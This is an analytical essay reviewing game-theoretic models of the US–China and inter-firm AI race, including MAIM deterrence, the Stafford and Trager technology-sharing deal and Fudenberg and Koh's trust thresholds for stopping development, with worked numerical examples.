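Critics of MAIM often begin with the comparison to nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, so both sides know what would trigger retaliation, whereas AI development has no comparable event. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on the wider literature on deterrence, which calls for a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. It concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions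 for stable deterrence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could look at the same evidence and both expect to win a confrontation. One could also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems.

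A leader could exploit this vagueness by advancing in steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Even recursive self-improvement, the most obvious candidate for a red line, would probably happen gradually. Delaney replies that a threat can deter even if its trigger is vague. Russia, for example, does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Delaney adds that a rival can reveal its limits by starting with minor interference, which leaves time to negotiate.

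Both replies are partly convincing, but they work better for preventing war than for stopping a determined leader. Russia can learn from one incursion before it tries the next, whereas a state that misjudges how close its rival is to superintelligence may not get a chance to correct its mistake. A response that starts small also takes time. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China enough time to notice and respond. With a faster one, China could be too late, and with a slower one, the United States might never gain a decisive lead.

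Good intelligence about an American project would not lead China to make a threat if the people reading it thought the project would fail. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current language models can lead to superintelligence.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Some critics think states would not dare to carry out the threat or could not do it effectively. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

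Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to prevent what looks like harmless activity, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Their argument implies that the threat is least credible early in the race, when interference would be easiest to contain, and most credible when little time is left to negotiate.

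The threat may also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts that deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that states may learn to protect their projects against covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of open military attack. In the example, the leader would then be less likely to back down quietly, so the rival would have to choose between accepting defeat and risking war.

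Fear of defeat makes the threat believable, but some experts doubt that the fear is justified. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all. According to Rendall and colleagues, one contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against a superintelligence. If China believed this, it would have less reason to sabotage an American project. The United States would also have less to gain from the project, so the loss of China's threat would matter less.

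*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and the task is to make them less likely to cause a war. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it does not show that they would lead to restraint, because the states in Root's model also sabotage each other.

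Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will restrain the United States. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, so the threat leads to a confrontation in two cases for every three in which it works. These are one researcher's judgments, but even someone who thought the threat much more credible would have to accept some risk of confrontation in order to get restraint.

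### A state that expects to lose

A state may also race because it thinks the alternative is defeat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the damage if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays in either case. Striking first is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

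(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If D is 100 and I is 5, victory has to be worth 950 when π is 10%, but only about 17 when π is 90%. Secure weapons keep π low, so a state can wait safely. The paper argues that there is no second strike in the race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. The loser also shares the catastrophe if the winner's AI goes wrong, so waiting protects a state from neither domination nor catastrophe.

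An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more. Pre-emption then means launching an unfinished system before the rival can launch its own. The article concludes that trust will not stop such a race and that the structure of the game has to change.

The threat of sabotage would change the game by giving a state that is falling behind an alternative to racing or surrendering. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that state threatens to stop its rival's project before it is finished. It could not rely on retaliating after the rival had won, as it could with a nuclear second strike. The threat can also make matters worse, since a leader that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work and finish quickly.

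A LessWrong post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that the threat would fail even if both states understood it. The post gives states three choices (cooperate, race or attack) and allows the prize for superintelligence to be infinite. Racing then always beats cooperating, so the post concludes that MAIM has no stable outcome. The argument is better read as showing that joint restraint is not an equilibrium when the prize is large enough, which doesn't mean the game has no equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finite payoffs and finitely many players and choices has at least one, though players may have to randomize.

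The post is right that an imperfect threat can fail to deter a leader if the prize is large enough. In the earlier example, a 95% chance of being stopped is not enough once success is worth more than 42. But treating the prize as infinite goes too far, because an infinite prize would justify any gamble, including nuclear war.

Its other strong point is that sabotage may only delay a project. If a failed bid leaves the leader almost as well off as restraint would have, say at 3.5 instead of 4, the chance of being stopped that is needed to deter it rises from 75% to 92%. A leader that loses little by failing can also try again. If the rival has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Sabotage can still slow AI development in this case, but through repeated interference rather than deterrence.

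### Red lines, nonproliferation or a joint slowdown

The coordination target in the deterrence account is a rule that neither state crosses an agreed red line or sabotages a rival that has stayed behind it. A clear line makes states more likely to respond when a rival crosses it and less likely to attack a rival that hasn't, and both changes make restraint more attractive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

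The rule also requires both states to remain vulnerable to sabotage, since a state that could sabotage without fear of being sabotaged could stop its rival and continue racing. The superpowers accepted something similar in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged it and kept racing. The United States might accept a slowdown if China limited its own development too, which a China frightened enough to sabotage would probably be willing to do.

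Root's final game suggests a narrower target, cooperation on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from spreading to others. This is easier than giving up a race because a state gains no lead over its main rival by letting others obtain the technology. Suppose controlling its own technology lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a leak from one or both states lowers each state's payoff by 5. Each should control its technology if it thinks the other is at least 20% likely to do so. However, the agreement would not limit the race between the two states.

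The two states would also have to agree on whom to exclude. The LessWrong post objects that governments want to keep weapons from groups that threaten them, but may see other groups as useful proxies. If a leak would lower one state's payoff by only 0.5, that state would not accept a loss of 1 to prevent it, and the agreement would fail.

The most ambitious target is a joint slowdown. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote it and the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is better prepared, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

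A slowdown would need less support from threats if both states valued it more. In the deterrence example, raising the value of joint restraint from 4 to 6 would lower the required chance of stopping a bid from 75% to 50%. The states could raise that value by making development safer or, judging by later models, by sharing the benefits.

Delaney describes the version of this target that MAIM implies, in which the two countries increase their capabilities slowly and together while each keeps the ability to stop the other. Whether that is better than the United States racing depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help with alignment, and how one values a future shared with China. The arrangement would have to last for years, perhaps decades, and without reliable verification each state would be under pressure to break out first.

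## The sharing model: a leader who pays others not to race

A leading state can also share some of its discoveries with a laggard in return for the laggard staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this exchange. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. OpenAI's founders made the same comparison in 2023, but they wanted a body to govern highly capable systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), not an exchange of technology for restraint.

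### Discoveries, failures and the final breakthrough

In each period, two states choose whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν, and each discovery adds one unit to a state's stock of basic AI knowledge. The leader starts G units ahead. Transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that ends the race, lies at some unknown level of knowledge. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same probability θ of being TAI, so the states never learn that they are close. Once a state discovers TAI, it gains τ in every period and the other state pays κ.

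A state that does research causes a failure with probability φ in each period, for example an accident with a newly deployed system, and each failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Knowledge that the leader shares carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it. But sharing a unit of knowledge halves the leader's benefit from it, from α to α/2 per period, while the other state gains α/2.

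If states ignore each other's past behavior, they race. Under the sharing rule, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit whenever it makes a discovery, so the gap stays at G. The leader does not share TAI itself. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard starts research, both race from then on.

Under this target, only the laggard holds back, while the leader continues at full speed and is certain to win. In the model, danger also comes only from basic AI, and TAI harms nobody except the loser. The deal therefore offers little to someone who fears TAI itself, and Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

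### When both sides keep the deal

In Stafford and Trager's main example, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. The expected loss from failures, λφ, is 0.25 per period for each state that does research. Both states discount payoffs by 5% per period, so a payoff of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today.

Handing over one unit lowers the leader's payoff by half of 0.9 in every later period, or 8.55 in total. In return, the leader avoids a race in which the laggard might overtake it, would cause failures of its own, and would gradually discover what the leader already knows. The payoffs give the following values.

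| Gap | Laggard's gain from staying out | Leader's gain from avoiding a race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 11.7 | the laggard races |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | both keep the deal |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.1 | the leader stops sharing |

At a gap of 1, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3, the danger of a race is too small for the leader to give up 8.55 to prevent it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A race is also an equilibrium at a gap of 2, so the two states have two stable outcomes at that gap, and both prefer the deal.

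The Goldilocks effect disappears if basic AI is worth little. When α is below about 0.33 in the example, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any payment. The effect also disappears if failures do a lot of harm. Once λφ reaches 0.45, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, to avoid harm from the laggard's accidents.

In the paper's model, higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If κ falls from 4 to 1, then whatever the gap, the laggard would accept the deal but the leader no longer offers it, because the leader too would lose less by being overtaken.

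The deal is harder to reach when a breakthrough seems close. When θ is 0.1, the states expect TAI after ten discoveries on average. When θ is 0.3, they expect it after three or four, which leaves the laggard little time to benefit from what it receives. The laggard then stays out of the race only if it is at least five units behind, but the leader shares only if it is at most three units ahead, so no gap satisfies both conditions.

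### What each side must believe

The laggard must expect the leader to keep sharing. Suppose the laggard stays out of the race at a gap of 2 and the leader never shares. The laggard finds out only when the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, by which time the laggard is three units behind or has already lost. Relative to its present position, the laggard can expect −14.2 in that case, compared with −4.7 from racing at once and −2.4 from a deal that holds. It should stay out only if it thinks the leader is at least 81% likely to share.

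The leader must expect that the laggard will not use the help to overtake it. If the laggard accepts a unit and then races, the leader has given up 8.55 and leads by two units instead of three. A leader that has just made a discovery should therefore share only if it thinks the laggard is at least 93% likely to stay out of the race.

These critical beliefs are high because the deal barely holds in this example. Doubling the harm from failures lowers them to 65% for the laggard and 76% for the leader. Even then, a state with no idea what the other will do should race.

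### Why cheating does not always pay

Stafford and Trager test the deal in two versions of the model that each remove one side's ability to check on the other.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. If it is lucky it may reach TAI first, and if it is not, it still receives the leader's technology and never falls further behind. But it has to pay for the research, and it cannot make extensive use of its discoveries without revealing them. A failure would also expose it and end the deal. In the example, secret research costs the laggard 1.25 per period, including the expected cost of failures. Winning instead of losing is worth 5 in every later period, or 95 today. If TAI has a 4% chance of arriving in each period, even a laggard that was sure of winning would gain about 3.8 per period from that prospect, so cheating can pay. If the chance is 0.4%, it would gain about 0.4, less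 than the research costs. (This leaves out what it could earn by later using its secret discoveries openly.)

The deal can survive without inspections because a laggard that already receives technology for free may not want to pay to develop its own. Doing without inspections works best when TAI is far away or failures are frequent or costly. States that expect TAI soon would need more monitoring, and they also have the most reason to want a deal.

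In the second version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything. The leader shares one unit on fixed dates, so the laggard only has to notice whether it arrives. Even an honest leader can fail to deliver. With a 40% chance of a discovery per period, it makes two discoveries in five periods on average, but none about 8% of the time. If a run without discoveries closes the gap, the leader has nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager still find that the deal is an equilibrium for some parameter values, provided that TAI is unlikely to come from any one discovery.

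In each version, at least one side can check. Stafford and Trager say that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice, though they expect the hiring and purchases needed for such cheating to be visible.

### Why technology can work where money fails

A leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but a laggard that receives one large sum can take it and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail, because the gap widens while the laggard stays out. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing shortly before that point. The leader expects that and stops paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard can always return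 to the race. Payments can still work for some parameter values, especially when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

This distinction matters for later proposals, which often treat these forms of payment as alternatives. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide them into sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and profits. They argue that a credible promise of benefits could make states less likely to race by leaving the loser better off. They also warn that sharing technology can narrow the gap and draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing access or profits carries less of this risk for the leader, but by the logic of Stafford and Trager's model, both are also easier to withdraw once the laggard has fallen behind. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on the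 Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the United States use money and monitored access to its private models to secure international agreements.

Most of this literature focuses on poorer countries. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) are concerned that AI could leave out billions of people, especially in Global Majority countries. Dennis and colleagues do consider a United States so dominant that it shares some benefits with its competitors, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect such programmes to face greater political and security obstacles.

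There is also a theoretical reason to expect a leader to refuse. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* models a leader and a laggard that divide their resources between arms and production and cannot fully protect what they produce. In this model, the leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology, and AI fits that description well.

### The nuclear bargain

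Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and some of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final treaty committed its members to the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful uses. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

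The history fits the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because several states were close to a bomb, and most other states accepted them because they were not too close. How much the technology mattered is disputed. The historian Dane Swango argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb. Security guarantees from allies also gave states a reason to forgo the bomb. Some studies find that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, which is the risk a leader in the model faces. Another study finds that the prospect of such help persuaded some states to join the treaty.

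The comparison is weaker for AI. Nuclear weapons already existed in 1968, so states knew what they were giving up, and the treaty also obliged the nuclear powers to disarm eventually. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that IAEA-style inspections would fail because AI is intangible and nearly impossible to contain. The sharing model depends less on inspections than a ban does, but a leader must still be able to keep its discoveries to itself, or it has nothing to offer.

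The greatest difference is that the laggards the treaty restrained were mostly much weaker than the superpowers. The treaty did not stop the superpowers from racing each other. Stafford and Trager note that, when giving up a technology, small countries protected by a large ally will accept risks that major powers would not. China is a major power with its own frontier AI companies, so the NPT is better evidence of how the United States and China might jointly restrain others than of how one might restrain the other.

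### A leader that does not want to share

The United States currently rejects the idea. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said he would rather not "integrate" AI efforts with China, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, adding that China wanted to stop American progress. Three days later, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. The two governments have agreed only to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

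Washington has also restricted one way China could use American technology without possessing it. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

Chip sales look somewhat more like the model. The United States has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which Trump called "semi-obsolete". In The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he says he would allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when something better has replaced them. Selling old technology as new arrives would keep the gap roughly constant, as the sharing rule does. But the United States is not asking for restraint in return, and the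 sales help China to race because chips are used for AI research.

Trump reasons like a leader in the model whose lead is too large for sharing to be worthwhile. The fear that an agreement would slow the United States down does not apply to this deal, because the leader never slows. A deal may still fail because the two sides judge the gap differently. Trump has said that Nvidia's chip puts the United States "10 years ahead of anybody" (News, *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete*, 2026). The American broadcaster VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the worked example, the true gap might be 2 while the leader thinks it is 3 and the laggard thinks it is 1. The leader would then see no reason to share and the laggard would see no reason to stay out of the race, although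 the deal would leave both better off.

### When the lead becomes decisive

In the model, the laggard accepts that it will lose and stays out of the race because the technology it receives before TAI arrives is worth more to it than a small chance of winning. Sharing also keeps the gap from growing during that period, so the laggard can keep the deal without losing its threat to race. After TAI arrives, the laggard has no moves left and the leader has no reason to give it anything, but the deal does not depend on a promise about that period. This partly answers the objection that the leader's promise is worth nothing once its lead is decisive.

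This is a poor deal for a state that fears domination. At a gap of 2, the leader gains 12.3 from the deal compared with racing, but the laggard gains only 2.2. If the leader could credibly commit to treating the laggard better afterwards, reducing its loss from 4 per period to 1, the laggard would accept the deal at a gap of 1 as well as 2. But nothing in the model would make the leader keep that promise, and Dennis and colleagues warn that AI leaders could go back on commitments to share and leave the recipients more dependent than before.

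The model also assumes that nobody can tell when TAI is about to arrive. In practice the leader would probably be the first to notice that its systems were close to a breakthrough. It would have a reason to hide this, because a laggard that knew would race while it still could. A laggard that suspects the leader is hiding something has the same reason to race early, even if the leader has shared everything it promised so far. The threat of sabotage could give the laggard some protection, but only if the laggard detected the breakthrough before the leader could defend against an attack.

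## The trust model: what a state must believe before it stops

In the pacing model, a developer risks little by slowing down because it can race again as soon as its rival does. Stopping permanently would be a larger gamble. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models restraint as a permanent stop and works out how much a developer must trust its rival before it stops. In an August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption of permanence on the grounds that rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation could cost so much that a developer could not restart in time to matter.

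The trust model starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The players in the model are therefore firms, though according to a footnote it may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

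### How far the race goes when nothing is hidden

Two firms start at the same level and advance at the same speed until they stop. As in the pacing model, each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard here depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. Each then keeps earning from what it has already built. Only developing new systems is therefore dangerous, as if reaching some unknown level of technology would trigger a disaster.

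Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. The race then ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its equally advanced rival was about to stop. In both cases, the firm stops when the hazard reaches the rate at which further development raises its profit.

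In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. Each firm's technology raises the value of its market at a rate of 0.3, and a firm that moves ahead also takes a larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. When the firms are level, further development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from the growing market and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 periods, which is the upper limit. A firm whose rival is stuck at the start soon has most of the market and little share left to win, so the lower limit is about 1.9 periods. Fiercer rivalry raises the upper limit, and a higher hazard lowers both limits.

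The proof of the upper limit works backward from the last firm still developing. At the limit, that firm gains nothing by going further, even though its rival has stopped, so it stops too. If both firms are still developing when they reach the limit, each knows that once it stops, the other will see this, find itself the last one left and stop at once. If it carries on, its rival will at best stand still, and even then the extra profit would not be worth the danger. Each therefore prefers to stop, as in a stag hunt in which one side moves first. With more than two firms, the same reasoning applies to one firm after another.

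Even in this well-informed race, the firms develop for too long. The payoffs imply that both would be best off stopping together after about one period, when the hazard reaches 0.3, because the market share that each gains by developing comes at the other's expense. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times before it, since at any earlier joint stop either firm could let the other stop and then carry on alone for a while. An early joint stop is therefore not a coordination target in this model, even if both firms want one.

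### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case to study delay and doubt separately from these questions of timing. Profit follows the same formula as in the pacing model, exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), and the hazard is a constant λ, whose size determines which game the firms play. If λ is below α − β, both firms would rather race together than stop together. If it is between α − β and α, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above α, a firm wants to stop if its rival also stops. The firms are then already past the upper limit, and both would stop immediately if news were instant and trust were complete.

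The paper's running example has α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, with a discount rate r of 0.1. A hazard of 1 means that a race ends in disaster after one period on average. Measured in multiples of a firm's current profit per period, stopping together is worth 1/r = 10. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74. (Fudenberg and Koh formally require r to exceed α − β, and their own example breaks this rule, but every payoff in it is still finite.)

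Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag, which lasts 1/ω periods on average. The detection rate ω is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and the danger continues. If the rival will stop as soon as it hears, stopping first is worth

0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + r + λ + β)

This is more than the 1.18 from racing forever if ω is above rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 in the example. When the lag averages more than 15 periods, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping first if its rival keeps racing until it learns of the stop. Both stopping at once is still an equilibrium, so there are two stable outcomes, compared with one when news is instant. When the lag averages less than 15 periods, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time.

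A firm would stop first even when the news takes 15 times as long, on average, as the expected wait for a disaster. The news then arrives before the disaster in only one case in 16, but the prize if it does is 10, and the firm gives up only 1.18 by trying. The result also depends on the lag being random, so that the news sometimes arrives almost immediately. If the lag were fixed, the same payoffs imply that racing forever would become an equilibrium at a lag of only 2.3 periods. A state that knew its rival's intelligence service needed a year to confirm anything would be in this harsher, fixed-lag situation.

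Firms may delay stopping even when detection is fast enough to rule out an endless race, because the firm that stops second ends up ahead. The result is a war of attrition, in which both firms want the race to end but each waits for the other to stop first. Faster detection shortens the wait. In the example, a firm gains about 7.5/ω by outlasting its rival when detection is fast, while each period in which both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5. The gain is therefore no more than what a firm loses if both race for one average detection lag (1/ω), so neither should hold out for long.

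Fudenberg and Koh generalize this result. When detection is fast enough, the race's expected overshoot of the upper limit shrinks in proportion to the detection lag. The guarantee is fairly loose. In the example, it applies only when the lag averages less than about a twentieth of a period, and even with a lag of a hundredth of a period, it allows an expected overshoot of up to 0.18 periods.

### A rival that might never stop

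So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if it had good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next give each firm a hidden type. With probability p, independently of the other firm, it is rational and has the payoffs above. Otherwise it is "crazy", as they call it, and never stops. A "crazy" firm need not be irrational for the results to hold, since a developer that believed the hazard was below α would also race whatever its rival did.

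Two rational firms can end their race in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other is rational and will soon hear of it, or both can stop on an agreed date. An agreed date avoids the delay before the other firm hears, but unless the firms trust each other completely, each is tempted to keep racing past the date until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. A firm that waits in this way does not fall behind if its rival never stops.

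The table gives the payoffs at a detection rate of 0.5, which means an average lag of two periods.

| Choice | What a rational rival does | Payoff if the rival is rational | Payoff if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | stops on the same date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Wait for confirmation | stops on the agreed date | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | races until it hears | 3.24 | 0.74 |
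| Race forever | races until it hears | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Waiting for confirmation is worth much less than stopping on the date because, two times out of three, disaster strikes before the confirmation arrives. Compared with waiting, stopping on the date gains 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 if the rival is rational and loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 if it is not. The formula for the critical belief still applies, with waiting in place of racing alone. A firm should stop on the date if it thinks its rival is rational with probability at least 0.44/(0.44 + 4.55), or about 9%. In the odds that Fudenberg and Koh use, p/(1 − p), this is about 0.096.

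A state that stops first loses the same 0.44 if its rival never stops. If the rival is rational, stopping first gains only 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 over racing forever, because the danger continues until the news arrives. The state must therefore believe that its rival is rational with a probability of at least 0.44/(0.44 + 2.07), or about 17% (odds of 0.211).

### Three zones of trust

These two thresholds divide the possible levels of trust into three zones.

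| Probability that the rival is rational | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Racing until disaster and stopping at once are both possible for rational firms |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and certain racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle zone there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms race and one where both stop, because even a rational firm will race if it expects its rival to race. Neither firm trusts the other enough to solve this problem by stopping first.

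When each firm thinks its rival is more than 17% likely to be rational, a firm that expected an endless race would do better to stop first, so an endless race between rational firms cannot be certain. It can still happen by chance if each firm randomizes over whether and when to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of this is at most the square of 0.211 divided by the odds that a rival is rational. The ratio is squared because both firms have to hold out, and if either firm's probability of holding out exceeded this ratio, the other would be certain to stop. This limit is a weak guarantee at a trust level of 20%, where it is 71%, but it falls to 24% at a trust level of 30% and to 4% at 50%.

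A firm's willingness to stop is little evidence that the world is safe, because the race ends only if both firms are rational. If the shared estimate is correct and each firm has a 9% chance of being rational, both are rational less than 1% of the time, and disaster follows otherwise. At 17%, both are rational 3% of the time. The chance of ending the race reaches one half only when each firm is 71% likely to be rational. The thresholds show when stopping is worthwhile for one firm, even though at these levels of trust the firm expects that stopping will probably not prevent disaster.

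### Why so little trust is enough here

A firm needs little trust to stop in the example because racing is worth almost nothing. A firm that races forever expects disaster after one period and gets 1.18, so it has little to lose by stopping alone and much to gain if the other side stops too. In the RAND example where the cost of racing was 3, a country needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back, because it lost 2 by holding back alone and gained only 1 from joint restraint compared with racing alone.

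The thresholds rise quickly when the technology is less dangerous. The table changes only the hazard and keeps the detection rate at 0.5.

| Hazard (λ) | Chance of disaster in one period of racing | Trust needed to keep to an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 45% | 38% |

At a hazard of 0.6, stopping first takes less trust than keeping to an agreed date. That hazard is only slightly above α, the rate at which development raises a firm's own profit, so a firm loses very little by racing on alone while it waits for confirmation. The middle zone disappears. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster when trust is below 38%, and an endless race is no longer certain above that level.

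The length of a period is arbitrary, since only the ratios between the rates matter. If a period lasts two years, the original example has a discount rate of 5% a year, a 39% chance of disaster in each year of racing and an average detection lag of four years. Few experts think AI is that dangerous. A lower hazard can still produce the same thresholds, but only if the gains from development and the discount rate are proportionally lower. For a technology expected to bring fast growth, the figures of 9% and 17% are much too optimistic.

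Stopping must also remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where it does not, for instance because existing systems could still escape control. A firm's decision then depends on how fast the hazard is growing and hardly at all on its level, because the firm bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops. In the example the hazard is constant, so stopping together would be worth 1/(r + λ), or 0.91. That is less than the 1.18 from racing, so no amount of trust would end the race. If the hazard were higher by the same amount at every level of technology, the firms would race for longer, because they would have less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

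This extension matters because people disagree about which kind of risk AI poses. The danger that the next training run could produce an uncontrollable system ends when development stops, but the danger of misuse of models that anyone can already copy continues. A stop is therefore worth far more to someone who fears an uncontrollable system than to someone who fears misuse, even if both estimate the same total risk.

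### How faster detection can destroy cooperation and then restore it

In this model, faster detection has two opposite effects, although discussions of AI agreements usually treat more verification as better. It helps a firm that stops first, because its rival finds out sooner and the danger ends sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop on a set date.

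Suppose each firm thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational, or odds of 0.09. The table shows what happens as detection improves.

| Detection rate | Average lag in periods | Trust needed to keep to an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | an agreed date can hold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | both race until disaster |
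| 1 | 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | both race until disaster |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | one firm can stop first |

The agreed date fails once the detection rate passes about 0.43, which means an average detection lag of 2.3 periods. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches about 1.79, an average lag of 0.56 periods. Between those rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster, although the firms could cooperate when detection was slower.

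The cooperation that returns is sequential. At a detection rate of 2, a firm loses so little by waiting for confirmation that neither would keep to an agreed date for stopping. One firm has to stop first, and the other follows if it is rational. The leader then gets 1.20 and the follower 1.75, compared with 1.18 each from racing forever. Each firm would therefore rather follow, so they now have to settle who goes first.

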